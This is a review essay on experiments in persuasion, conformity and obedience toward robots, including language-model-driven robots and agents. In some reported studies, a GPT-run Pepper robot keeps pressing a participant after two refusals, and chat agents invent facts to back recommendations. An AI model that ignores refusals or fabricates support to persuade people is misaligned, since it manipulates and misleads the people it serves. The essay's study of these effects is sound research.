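Attempts at persuasion can also backfire. When people feel that someone is trying to take away their freedom to choose, they often become angry, think of objections and cling to their original choice. Psychologists call this reactance. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* treats it as one of several reasons why people don't comply with a robot. A spoken request may solve the problem if someone ignored a robot's beep because they didn't notice or understand it. But a clearer request probably won't help if they understood the beep and resented it, and for such cases the framework recommends making the robot friendlier or having it justify its request.

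A robot's face can affect how much reactance it provokes. In Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018), *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, a SociBot gave advice in a game about making a drink for an alien. The robot was more persuasive, gained more trust and provoked less reactance with upturned eyebrows and lips than with a downturned face. Participants also felt more reactance towards a robot of the opposite gender, whereas the museum visitors in Boston tended to prefer one. These results are hard to reconcile, which is another reason not to base a design on either.

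The evidence is less clear on whether lifelike behaviour reduces resistance. In Ghazali and colleagues' *Pardon the Rude Robot* (2017), social cues lessened reactance to bossy language, but in their *Poker Face Influence* (2018), a robot with minimal social cues provoked less reactance than a more expressive one. Perhaps a friendly manner softens a rude sentence but makes a polite one feel more like pressure. The two experiments don't establish this, but they suggest that designers can't count on expressiveness to make people more cooperative.

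Liu and colleagues did, however, find several studies in which negative feedback from a robot increased compliance, including experiments by Jaap Ham and Cees Midden with a robot that said "bad" when people wasted energy. In another study, a robot motivated people doing squats by asking "Can you even make it?" These robots criticised how well people were doing something they had already agreed to do, whereas a robot that tells people which charity to support interferes with the choice itself. Reactance is a response to threatened freedom, so it makes sense that criticism would do less damage in the first case.

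People may also resist because they doubt the robot's motives. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025) reports five experiments on salesclerks, in which humanlike service robots seemed less sincere when they tried to persuade customers. This affected customers' attitudes and behaviour. The explanation relies on persuasion knowledge, which is what people have learned about the tactics others use to influence them. Shoppers know that a salesclerk may compliment them to make a sale, and they more readily suspect a robot of the same motive when it resembles a salesclerk more closely.

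This result is a problem for anyone who hopes that humanlike design will make robots more persuasive. According to the theory that computers are social actors, people treat machines much as they treat one another, but people don't trust everyone they meet. If a robot takes over a job that customers associate with manipulation, their social responses may make it less persuasive. Similar doubts arise outside shops. Liu and colleagues quote a participant in a different study who liked a robot's show of goodwill but was "just not sure if he (the robot) is sincere".

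Most robots that promote exercise or healthy eating avoid confrontation. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of such robots. In 20 studies the robot praised people, and in only two it gave negative feedback to motivate them. Other robots demonstrated exercises, explained the benefits of drinking water, or raised a glass to invite people to drink with them. Six presented themselves as experts or cited scientific evidence, a mild use of the authority that experiments on obedience test more directly.

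Exercise must be repeated to improve health, but 14 of the 18 laboratory studies in the review and 11 of the 20 field studies consisted of a single session. People may work hard for a robot on the first day because it is new to them, and then lose interest. In one exception, which lasted between three and six months, a robot accompanied people exercising on treadmills in a rehabilitation centre. Xu and colleagues also criticise the way researchers measure motivation, often with a single question, such as how much more motivated people feel. A person can report feeling much more motivated and still not exercise the next day.

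Long-term use would also change the ethical question. Xu and colleagues place persuasive robots on a "delicate boundary" between support and coercion, and are particularly concerned about warnings, criticism and unflattering comparisons. People would find these harder to escape from a robot in their home than in a laboratory session that ends after an hour.

### Robots that compose their own arguments

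A scripted robot gives everyone the same argument, while a generative social robot can answer objections and adapt its case to the listener. Language models are already persuasive in writing. *Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which GPT-4 was better than human debaters at changing people's opinions. Experiments on persuasion by robots that use such models are newer and still small.

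In their 2025 pilot study, Vonschallen and colleagues connected a Pepper robot to a version of GPT-4 and adapted Ghazali's donation task. Twelve people each divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each decision, Pepper argued for whichever option the person had given least. Participants could question the robot for as long as they liked before deciding again.

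People followed Pepper's suggestions in 22 of 36 attempts (61%). They agreed most often about food (nine times out of 12) and least often about charity (six times). Pepper usually made a short argument and then suggested a small change, such as moving ten francs. It also often complimented people on their questions. One participant followed all three of its suggestions but said it wasn't persuasive at all.

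Vonschallen and colleagues drew no statistical conclusions from the 61%, and it is not an estimate of how persuasive generative robots are. The 36 attempts came from only 12 people, and someone who agrees once is likely to agree again. The study also had no control group that reconsidered without hearing an argument. This matters especially because Pepper always supported the least popular option. A person who has given 10 francs to one charity and 60 to another has more room to raise the first figure than to lower it, so any reconsideration would tend to look like successful persuasion. The food task always came last, when people had become used to talking to the robot, so its higher score may have had nothing to do with food.

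The comparison between versions of the robot is even weaker, because each group had only four people. Pepper wore a jacket and glasses in two of the three versions, and in one of these its instructions also mentioned its clothes and its role as a professional adviser. People followed nine of 12 suggestions from this version, seven of 12 from the other dressed version, and six of 12 from the undressed one. Replacing one participant who rejected every suggestion with one who accepted them all would change a group's total by three, which is the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

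The transcripts are more informative than the percentages because they show how Pepper's behaviour varied. Pepper had instructions to hold its position without compromise. It once kept trying to persuade a participant who had clearly refused twice, but on two other occasions it stopped, even though the participant had asked for its opinion. Experimenters who use language models therefore can't assume that everyone in a group receives the same treatment. This variability also affects users, since a robot that accepts refusals when a company tests it might sometimes ignore them later.

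In *Never say never*, Vonschallen and colleagues removed half of this variation by fixing what the human said. They told ChatGPT-3.5 to play a robot taking a patient to physiotherapy, and gave it the same four patient replies each time. In the first two, the patient wasn't in the mood. In the third, the patient had a painful knee, and in the fourth, seemed to have the flu. The researchers generated 14 dialogues with different background information, such as the patient's age or an instruction to be assertive.

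In every dialogue, the model stopped urging the patient to go once the flu came up. The painful knee was a harder test. In 11 of the 14 dialogues, the model recommended an adjusted session, often suggesting that this might relieve the pain, although nothing in its instructions indicated that it would. That advice could be sensible or harmful, depending on what was wrong with the knee. A robot can talk a patient into something unsafe even if it is polite and sympathetic throughout.

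The researchers then had 27 people read five of the dialogues and rate each message, including on whether it would have convinced them. Messages that seemed assertive were rated much more persuasive, while expressive ones had a smaller advantage. Telling the model to be assertive and expressive increased both qualities. But one of the four items used to measure assertiveness was whether the message was motivating, which is close to whether it was persuasive, so some of the connection comes from the questionnaire itself. No robot was present, and the readers were judging pressure on a fictional patient to get out of bed, which is much less likely to cause reactance than pressure on the readers themselves.

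Information about the patient's age and former job also seemed to make the messages slightly more persuasive, while information about physiotherapy and the time of day did not. This result needs checking against the data, because the paper's description of the five dialogues and its table disagree about which dialogue used which of these two kinds of information. The dialogue that the table lists under age and profession was also the only one of the 14 that never mentioned the benefits of physiotherapy, so it would be surprising if it were the more persuasive of the two.

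*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) turns the idea behind these dialogues into a theory, the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model. Researchers can decide what a scripted robot says, but they can influence a language model only indirectly, through the knowledge available to it. The theory divides this knowledge into self-knowledge (such as the robot's role and personality), user-knowledge (such as a person's age and preferences) and context-knowledge (such as facts about the subject). This knowledge shapes the robot's words and gestures, which affect what people think of the message and the robot, and in turn whether they change their minds.

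In the first test, 113 people discussed decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment online with a GPT-4 chat agent, not a robot, and could then revise their choices. The agent was more persuasive when it had information about the user or the subject, mainly because people thought better of the agent and then of its message. Giving it a personality had no significant effect. But in the physiotherapy ratings, personality had the largest effect and information about the subject had none.

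The two studies differ in enough ways to explain their different results. Readers of a dialogue may notice a confident tone, while people making an investment decision need facts, and the personality instructions in the online test may have been too weak to have an effect. But a theory limited to the claim that knowledge affects persuasion is compatible with either result. It would be easier to test if it predicted which kind of knowledge matters in which situation. The online test also skipped the middle step, the agent's behaviour, because researchers have no reliable way to measure it yet.

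The theory is still in an early form, but companies and regulators could already use it. If information about users makes a system more persuasive, they can limit its influence by restricting its access to that information. Restricting its information about the subject is riskier, because agents without such information in the online test sometimes invented facts to support their recommendations.

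None of these studies shows whether a language model becomes more persuasive when it has a body. The physiotherapy and online experiments had no robot, and the Pepper pilot had no comparison condition. Callie Kim, Christine Lee and Bilge Mutlu (2024) compared a robot run by a language model with text and voice systems and found that the robot was better at engaging people in conversation, but people can enjoy a conversation without being persuaded by it. To isolate the body's effect on persuasion, an experiment would need to have the same model argue the same case through a robot, a loudspeaker and a screen. It would also need enough participants to detect a modest difference, and a decision that requires them to give something up.

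A robot can also influence people without arguing for anything. Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025), in *See You Later, Alligator*, had 58 people build a structure from plastic pipes with the help of a faceless industrial robot arm. The arm spoke only about the task to half of them, while to the other half it also made small talk written by GPT-4o, partly based on interests they had mentioned beforehand. All 29 people in the small-talk group talked back, and 19 kept chatting after asking for the last pipe. The small-talk group reported much better rapport with the robot and took longer to finish than the other group, although they spent no more time working.

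Some of this was enjoyment or curiosity, and one participant said goodbye with "See you later, alligator". But some people felt obliged to answer. One wanted to finish the job and couldn't explain afterwards why they hadn't told the robot to hand over the part. Another felt bad about ending the conversation when the task was done, because the robot kept asking questions. These are individual comments, and the researchers didn't measure how common such feelings were. They are still notable because nobody had designed the arm to keep people talking. It was instructed to make conversation, and it is hard to leave a conversation politely when the other party keeps asking questions.

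Pineda and colleagues suspect that having a body adds to this social pressure. That is consistent with the way people close a chat window mid-conversation without saying goodbye, but the experiment can't confirm it because every participant worked with the same robot arm.

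## Experiments on group pressure from robots

In most of the persuasion experiments, a robot tried to win over one person by arguing, flattering or encouraging. A group can also influence someone just by agreeing on an answer that the person thinks is wrong. To find out whether robots can do this, researchers have repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment using a group of robots.

### Asch's experiment and the two reasons for conforming

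In 1951, Asch sat eight people in a row and had them say aloud, one after another, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Seven of the eight were actors. The actors all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds, and these 12 are known as critical trials. The task was easy. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that 37 people who wrote down their answers, without hearing anyone else's, were wrong less than 0.7% of the time.

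People who heard the actors went along with them in 32% of the critical trials, and about a quarter of participants never did, according to *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018). *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) gives a rate of 37%, citing a report Asch published in 1956. Conformity depended heavily on unanimity. When one other person gave the correct answer, it fell to about 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

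In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named two kinds of conformity. In informational conformity, someone who is unsure treats the group's answer as evidence. In normative conformity, someone who thinks the group is wrong agrees anyway, to fit in. Asch's line-judging task mainly tested normative conformity, because participants could see the right answer for themselves, although some said afterwards that they had begun to question their own perception, as Beckner, Racz and colleagues (2016) mention in *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots*.

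In the robot versions, robots take the actors' places and give scripted wrong answers. Researchers compare the participants' errors with those of people who do the task alone. Some studies also include a group with human actors to check whether the procedure can produce conformity at all.

### Adults who ignored the robots

*A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Rácz and colleagues, 2014) found that adults conformed to a group of people but not to a group of robots. An article by Beckner and colleagues, from the same team, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail, so the two reports should not count as separate failures to find conformity to robots.

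The detailed report covers 78 students in New Zealand. Nineteen sat with four Nao robots, 23 sat with four actors, and 36 worked alone, 18 on each of two tasks. The robots wore different outfits and spoke in the actors' recorded voices. One task used lines, some of them hard to tell apart. In the other, everyone in the row gave the past tense of a different verb, and the robots or actors always used the regular "-ed" ending, even when this produced errors such as "runned". The table shows the share of verbs that participants also gave a regular ending.

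| Type of verb | Alone | With robots | With actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the irregular form is normal (ran) | 6% | 11% | 27% |
| Both forms are normal (dived, dove) | 39% | 43% | 59% |

The differences between working alone and sitting with robots were small and not statistically significant. On the easy lines, people made errors 2% of the time alone and 1% with robots. The actors had a clear effect on both tasks, so the procedure worked.

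The robot group had only 19 people, however, so the experiment can't exclude a modest effect. For the unambiguous items, the report's estimate is compatible with the robots either dividing the odds of a conforming answer by about three or multiplying them by nine.

Vollmer and colleagues followed Asch's original experiment more closely, with 18 rounds of easy line comparisons. Of their 60 adults, 20 worked alone, 20 sat with three actors, and 20 sat with three Nao robots. The robots blinked, fidgeted and sometimes looked at the participant after answering. Adults who sat with actors made significantly more errors in the critical trials than adults who worked alone, but those who sat with robots did not.

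Even the human actors had much less influence than Asch's actors did. The statistics that Vollmer and colleagues report correspond to 29 conforming answers in 240 critical trials, or 12%. This is consistent with a review of 133 repetitions of Asch's experiment, which found that conformity has declined since the 1950s. The low rate also makes any weaker effect of robots hard to detect in a group of 20 participants.

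Vollmer and colleagues see their result as challenging the theory that computers are social actors, which predicts an automatic social response at any age. Adults may respond socially to robots in other ways, but in this experiment they were willing to disagree with the robots.

### Adults who changed their answers

Salomons and colleagues suspected that robots had failed to sway adults because the robots' answers were so obviously wrong, so they chose a game with no objectively right answer. Thirty adults played 20 rounds with three MyKeepons, snowman-shaped robots 15 cm tall. In each round, players received a word, such as "irony", and picked the best match from six whimsical drawings. They could then change their choice before another robot, the game master, announced the official answer.

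Only half the participants saw how many players had initially picked each card before making their final choice. In six critical rounds, the robots all picked the same plausible card, which was different from the participant's. Participants who saw the initial choices switched to the robots' card 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who didn't. This difference shows that people weren't simply changing their minds at random. The robots stayed silent in these rounds, so they did not talk anyone into switching.

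Participants who switched to the robots' choice could have been responding to information, pressure or both. Salomons and colleagues looked for evidence of each in people's behaviour and in a questionnaire. In the round with the word "control", every participant initially chose the same drawing, a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched to the robots' choice. If pressure alone were enough, some of them should have switched even when the answer seemed clear.

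People also became less willing to follow the robots after a bad experience. Those who had switched and been right switched again in the next critical round 55% of the time, compared with 29% for those who had switched and been wrong. This suggests that they were judging how reliable the robots were, but the percentages are very imprecise because they come from at most 26 switches.

When the researchers asked participants why they had changed their answers, 69% of those who saw the robots' choices said that the robots seemed clever or that a majority is usually right. Nobody mentioned peer pressure. But a third of the comparison group, who had not seen the robots' first choices, also said that the robots had led them to change answers. People's explanations of their own behaviour are therefore unreliable.

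Salomons and colleagues also asked participants directly, in a separate question, about pressure. They report that people who saw the robots' choices felt more pressure, and that those who felt more pressure conformed more. (The paper describes a rating scale on which higher numbers mean less pressure, but this is probably a slip.) They conclude that the conformity was mostly informational, with some pressure as well. In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, a later experiment with 63 people, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues concluded that robots cause both informational conformity and conformity from pressure.

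The 2018 game could not fully separate the effect of information from the effect of group pressure, because the display of first choices gave people information and also showed them that they were outnumbered. Their final choices then appeared on a shared screen under their names. Letting some players make their final choice in private would keep the information but remove much of the pressure. In Asch's experiments, people who wrote their answers privately tended to resist the group.

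### Difficulty, trust and the number of robots

Task difficulty explains much of the disagreement between these studies. On an easy task, robots can influence people only by making them reluctant to stand out, and adults seem to feel little such reluctance with robots. But the robots' choice may be useful evidence when the task is ambiguous. Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, found a similar effect with 17 adults and two Furhats, which are robot heads with projected faces. Participants chose which of two almost equally suitable words described a set of images. When both robots disagreed with them, participants changed their answer about a quarter of the time and took longer to decide.

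But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Beckner and colleagues also used ambiguous lines and verbs and still found no significant conformity to robots. Trust may account for the difference. Native English speakers have little reason to think a robot knows better than they do whether to say "dived" or "dove", especially after hearing it say "runned". In the card game, the robots sometimes agreed with the official answer, and in three of the six critical rounds their choice was correct. However, Salomons and colleagues did not measure trust before the game, so its role is inferred from what people did after the robots were wrong.

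*Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect* (Shiomi and Hagita, 2019) tested whether a larger group of robots would have more influence. In the experiment, 54 adults compared lines that differed by 1 to 3 mm after hearing wrong answers from small humanoid robots. People gave the robots' answer significantly more often with six robots than with two or four. Nobody did the task alone, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these answers were ordinary mistakes, but such mistakes would not explain why six robots had more effect than four. Women conformed more than men and were also less confident in their own answers, which would give them more reason to rely on the robots' answers.

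Humanlike appearance is a less promising explanation. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites evidence that people feel more pressure to conform when robots look or behave more like humans, but the snowman-shaped MyKeepons influenced adults and the humanoid Naos didn't. Whether people see the robots as part of their own group may matter more. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes a version of Asch's experiment in which people conformed 58% of the time to members of their own group and 8% to outsiders. Adults who regard robots as outsiders would have little reason to seek their approval.

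Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, object that people are more likely to meet one robot among several humans than an all-robot group. They studied groups with a minority of robots and concluded that a robot can cause normative conformity in adults. Their conclusion is compatible with Vollmer's result if a robot has more influence when humans are also present.

### What the findings on children establish

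Vollmer and colleagues repeated their experiment with 43 children aged seven to nine at a school in the Plymouth area. Twenty-two children sat with the three Naos and 21 worked alone. The children with robots were significantly less accurate in the critical trials, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

That 74% is a share of the children's errors, not the rate at which they conformed. The reported statistics correspond to 65 errors in 264 critical trials. In 48 of those errors, or about 18% of critical trials, the child gave the same answer as the robots. Some of these matches were probably coincidences, because each round had only two wrong lines to choose from. If ordinary mistakes were split equally between the two, the robots caused about 31 wrong answers, or 12% of critical trials.

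The experiment is good evidence that the robots' answers influenced these children. If the robots had merely distracted them, the children should also have done worse in the six rounds when the robots were right, but they did not.

The experiment doesn't establish that the children gave in to pressure. The experimenter had told them they were taking an "eye test", and a child who heard three robots agree may have concluded that the robots saw better. Vollmer told Bruce Bower of *Science News* that children may see a robot as a social character instead of a machine, but the experiment did not test this. The children may also have thought the robots spoke for the adult in charge. Vollmer and colleagues reply that robots usually belong to someone, so they could pass on their owner's influence outside the laboratory too. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but the experiment doesn't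 show whether children would defer to a robot that no adult had introduced.

The experiment also doesn't show that children find robots as influential as other children, because it had no group with human peers. Such a group is hard to arrange, since several children would have to act convincingly. The comparison with adults comes from two separate experiments, one in a university laboratory and one in a school, and neither included anyone between the ages of nine and 18, so it can't show when resistance develops. It also can't show whether children would follow robots on matters they care about more than the length of a line. Vollmer and colleagues nevertheless think the result justifies discussing protective measures for children, including regulation.

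### Two robots with one sales pitch

A group of robots that openly tries to persuade someone may be no more effective than a single robot. In *Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024), 73 people chose between two fictional energy drinks, Energise and Hyped-Up. One or two robots then delivered a pitch that depended on the choice, and the participants chose again. People were more receptive to a single robot than to a pair, and Nao was more persuasive than the much taller Pepper.

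This doesn't contradict Shiomi and Hagita, whose robots answered a question of fact. Agreement among several observers about a line can seem like independent evidence, whereas a second robot promoting the same drink can seem to repeat the same advertisement. The second robot may also have made the attempt at persuasion more obvious. *Impact of Robot Size and Number on Human–Robot Persuasion* had only 73 participants, spread over different numbers and sizes of robot, so the single robot's advantage needs confirmation. Participants also rated the robots before making their second choice, which gave them time to reflect on the pitch.

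### Watching another listener change its mind

Designers can also add a second listener rather than a second persuader. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested this in text chats with 480 people in Japan. An agent running on GPT-4.1 encouraged healthier eating. In three of the four groups, a second agent, Yuu, joined as a fellow listener and at first raised doubts. Yuu accepted the advice in the third of five turns in two of these groups and never accepted it in the other. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

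Sasaki and Inaba used a five-point scale to measure how much people's answers about their eating habits changed. The table compares the average change in each group with the change among people who had no fellow listener.

| Fellow listener | Difference from no fellow listener | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, after a friendly chat | +0.27 | No |
| Persuaded, no chat | −0.16 | No |
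| Not persuaded, after a friendly chat | −0.36 | Yes |

When Yuu had chatted with the participant first, a persuaded Yuu did significantly better than an unpersuaded one, but not significantly better than no Yuu at all. The clearest effect was therefore that a sceptical companion made people harder to persuade. Participants may have been convinced by some of the objections the unpersuaded Yuu kept raising, rather than conforming to its view.

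The turn-by-turn ratings are better evidence that people followed Yuu. Looking back over the conversation, participants who saw Yuu persuaded reported a sharp rise in their own acceptance at that turn. The group whose Yuu remained unpersuaded reported no such rise at the same point. However, before the conversation, all participants had practised judging whether Yuu had accepted an argument, which may have hinted at what the researchers expected.

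These participants only read text on a screen, but Sasaki and Inaba also describe a 2019 experiment by Sho Kaneko and colleagues that used a humanoid robot. In that experiment, watching the robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. A shop could stage such a conversation between two machines it controls, and customers might mistake the second machine's agreement for an independent opinion.

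## Laboratory experiments on obedience to robots

The robots in the conformity experiments gave wrong answers but never gave orders. People can obey an order because of who gave it, even if they think it is pointless or wrong. Most experiments on whether people obey robots this way are milder versions of one that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s.

### Milgram's procedure and its milder versions

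Milgram told 40 men that they were helping with a study of learning and memory. Each man acted as the "teacher". According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a chapter in an open textbook, an accomplice played the "learner" and an experimenter in a grey lab coat supervised. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to press a switch that appeared to give him an electric shock. The shocks increased with each mistake, up to 450 volts. They were fake, but the teachers believed they were real. In the best-known version, the teachers could hear the learner's scripted cries of pain from another room.

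When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave a series of increasingly firm prods. About 65% of the teachers continued to 450 volts, apparently enough to kill. The switches also recorded how far the others were willing to go.

Ethics rules no longer allow Milgram's full procedure. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that researchers may still use a version that stops at 150 volts, the tenth button, if they take care of participants' mental state afterwards. Researchers call this "obedience lite". It covers only the first third of Milgram's 450-volt scale, so participants who complete it have gone much less far than those who completed the original.

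Other researchers have replaced the shocks with boring work. Participants still face growing pressure to continue after they want to stop, but they lose only their own time, so obedience in these experiments is not evidence that people would hurt someone on a robot's orders.

### Renaming files for a robot

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba had people change the extensions of computer files from "jpg" to "png" by hand. The files came in batches of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and participants didn't know how many batches there were. Finishing all 6,660 files within the 80-minute limit would have meant renaming more than one a second, so participants could end the session early only by objecting five times despite prompts to continue.

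The experimenter was a man in a lab coat for some participants and, for others, a Nao robot that sat on a desk, looked around the room and gestured emphatically when it urged them to go on. According to the researchers, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a hidden operator controlled the robot from the next room. The researchers told participants that the engineering department had asked for help testing a robot with highly advanced artificial intelligence, and warned them that it needed "thinking time", which gave the operator a chance to respond.

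Under the man, 86% of participants kept working for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% under the robot. Haring and colleagues report that people protested to the robot more often and sooner than to the man. Some argued with it before reluctantly going back to work. In *Placing robots in positions of authority*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) concluded only that people were less obedient to "our particular robot" than to a human. This caution is sensible because a small, childlike robot differs from a man in a lab coat in size, clothing and voice as well as in being a machine.

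The researchers had told participants twice that they could quit whenever they liked, so those who stayed for the robot had no penalty to fear. But the cover story may have given them another reason to stay. If they believed they were testing a new robot, they might have thought a longer session would help its engineers, however silly its orders were.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, tested whether a robot's form or apparent autonomy affected obedience. Besides the Nao, they used a disc-shaped Roomba and a computer server with lights and sounds. Obedience rates were 46% for the Nao, 38% for the Roomba and 50% for the server, compared with 86% for the human. The researchers found no effect of form or of whether the robot seemed autonomous or remote-controlled.

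The figures for the man and the Nao match those from 2013, and Cormier and James Young worked on both papers. The later article therefore probably includes the original sessions, in which case the match is not a replication. The 2015 report by Geiskkovitch and colleagues covered 32 people, 44% of whom obeyed. With so few people per robot, one more refusal could lower a group's rate by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the three robots is unreliable. Still, the Nao's face and gestures gave it no apparent advantage over a box with lights.

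Geiskkovitch and colleagues suspect that perceived authority matters more. This is plausible, but researchers need to measure perceived authority separately from obedience. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because the only evidence that the robot had authority is that people obeyed it.

In a study published in 2025, Konrad Maj and colleagues used the file task in Poland with a Pepper robot. According to SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss*, the robot or a human experimenter gave verbal encouragement whenever a participant seemed reluctant, for example by pausing for more than ten seconds. Pepper got 63% of participants to obey and the human got 75%, a gap of 12 points compared with 40 in Manitoba. Pepper is about twice as tall as Nao, and people may have grown more used to talking machines, but neither experiment can show whether these differences narrowed the gap.

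The robot's group also did less work. On average, they renamed 224 files, against 355 for the human's group, and took 82 seconds per file instead of 23. If both groups worked for the same length of time, the number of files implies that people took about 1.6 times as long per file with the robot, but the reported time per file is about 3.6 times as long. A few people who almost stopped working could explain the discrepancy, because they would greatly raise the average time per file but have less effect on the average number of files.

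In *Can robots be managers, too?*, Young and Cormier (2014) suggested that robots could one day take over a manager's easier duties. The Polish results give employers reason to be cautious about trying this, because a worker can obey a robot by staying at the desk until the session ends and still get very little done.

### A coach that insists on more practice

In Manitoba, the human was the experimenter, so people may have obeyed him because of his position rather than because he was human. Haring's experiments with radar images offer a fairer comparison. A separate experimenter introduced each coach, human or robot, as a helper called Alex, and all the coaches used the same prods.

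The wording of these prods also helps to distinguish obedience from persuasion, because by the last one people had little reason to continue except that the coach insisted. In the second prod, the coach gave them a reason, saying that their performance "could be improved". In the third, the coach admitted that it was adequate. In the fourth, the coach said it was sufficient but that more practice was "absolutely essential". Meanwhile, the screen displayed invented scores just above the pass mark.

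The table shows how much practice people did, on average, between their first and fifth requests to move on to the test.

| Coach | Civilians: minutes | Civilians: images | Cadets: minutes | Cadets: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 86 | 27.6 | 121 |
| Nao | 9.6 | 28 | 8.8 | 29 |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 | 32 | 11.4 | 42 |
| Baxter | not used | not used | 7.8 | 33 |

People first asked to stop after about nine minutes of practice. Those with a robot ended up practising for roughly twice that long, and those with a human for more than three times as long. Two of the civilians completely ignored the Roomba's requests.

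Civilians practised for an average of 15.6 minutes with a coach in the room and 11.7 minutes with a coach on live video. The difference was statistically significant only after Haring and colleagues controlled for how long each person had practised before the first prod. They note that Milgram also found more obedience when the person giving orders was nearby.

The second experiment involved 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. Haring's team thought military training might make people more compliant, and the large Baxter robot might be more imposing than the other two. But the cadets practised for the robots about as long as the civilians had, and Baxter was no more effective than the smaller robots.

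The cadets practised longer for the human coach than the civilians had, although the researchers did not test this difference statistically. Rank may explain the difference, since the coach was a fourth-year cadet and most of the academy's participant pool were in their first year. If military obedience depends on rank, there was no reason for it to extend to a robot without rank.

Haring's participants identified targets just as accurately for the robots as for the human, whereas people in the Polish experiment slowed down for Pepper. The tasks may explain the difference. Haring's participants expected a test, so they had a reason to practise properly, while those in the Polish experiment gained nothing from renaming thousands of files.

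### Electric shocks on a robot's orders

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used the ten-button version of Milgram's shock machine. Twenty people took orders from a professor and 20 from a robot, with the supposed victim in the next room. The researchers excluded volunteers who might know about Milgram's work.

In each group, 18 of the 20 people pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland reports that one person refused the professor at the seventh button and another at the ninth, while both people who refused the robot stopped at the eighth. Maj said that, to the team's knowledge, no earlier study had shown that people were willing to harm another person on a robot's orders.

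That conclusion depends on whether participants believed the shocks were real. Even someone who had never heard of Milgram might have assumed that a university would not let a robot injure people. If many participants thought so, their obedience shows trust in the university's safety rules more than willingness to cause harm. The same doubt applies to the professor's group, so it affects the comparison less than the 90% figure.

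### Why the gap appears in dull tasks

People obeyed the robot as much as the professor in the shock-machine experiment, but they obeyed robots less than humans in the Manitoba, Polish and radar-image experiments. The short shock scale could have hidden a difference. Nearly everyone obeyed the professor, so the robot could hardly have done better. The refusals came at the seventh, eighth and ninth buttons, near the end of the procedure, so people who would have defied the robot at 200 volts never had the chance.

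The groups were also small. If the robot's true obedience rate had been 78%, 12 points below the professor's result, there would still have been about a one in seven chance that at least 18 people in a group of 20 obeyed. The experiment therefore can't rule out a gap like the one Maj found for the file task, but it makes a gap of 40 points, like Cormier's, very unlikely under the same conditions. National differences don't explain the contrast well, because researchers from the same Polish university found a gap with one task and not with the other.

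The tasks also make different demands. Pressing ten buttons takes little effort, and each shock is only slightly stronger than the last, so there is no obvious point at which to refuse. Renaming files becomes more tedious by the minute. It also gives people much longer to wonder whether the person or robot in charge is worth obeying, and they can quit without harming anyone.

A human supervisor may also make people feel embarrassed about giving up. Someone who walks out on a man who has been sitting nearby for an hour risks looking lazy or disappointing him, and people may feel this less with a robot. In the shock experiment, concern for the learner gives people a respectable reason to stop, whoever is in charge. This would explain why replacing the human with a robot mattered more for dull work than for giving shocks. Researchers could test this by having the human supervisor leave the room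 and send the prods as text. If embarrassment explains the gap, obedience to the human should then fall to about the robot's level.

### Why an authoritative robot persuaded less

Giving a robot authority can also reduce its influence. *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) tested two kinds of authority. Formal authority comes from a role, such as boss, teacher or parent. Real authority is control over decisions that matter to someone, such as whether they receive money. A manager who can't promote or dismiss anyone has formal authority but little real authority.

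University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes an experiment in which 32 participants did difficult attention and memory tasks with a Pepper robot. The robot suggested answers, and the researchers measured how far people changed their answers towards its suggestions. For some participants, Pepper was the experimenter, and they dealt with nobody else. For others, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper. Each person did three tasks twice, once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with Pepper imposing financial penalties for wrong ones.

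Pepper was more persuasive when it acted as a helper than when it acted as the experimenter, and more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. Saunderson and Nejat explain the effect of rewards by prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain something and to take risks when they stand to lose something. If participants followed the robot more often when they could win money, they presumably regarded its suggestions as safer than their own guesses. However, University of Toronto Engineering describes the rewards as coming first. If everyone did the tasks in that order, participants may have followed the robot less during the penalties because they had become more confident in their own judgement or more tired of the robot.

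Saunderson and Nejat suggest several reasons why the authoritative robot had less influence. People may not have accepted a robot as a legitimate authority, since few had encountered robots in such roles. They may also have found it domineering or felt that it threatened their freedom to decide, which would be an example of reactance. Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts* reports that participants called this version of Pepper "inhuman" and "creepy". The aversion seemed particularly strong among men, but dividing 32 people by role and sex leaves very small groups.

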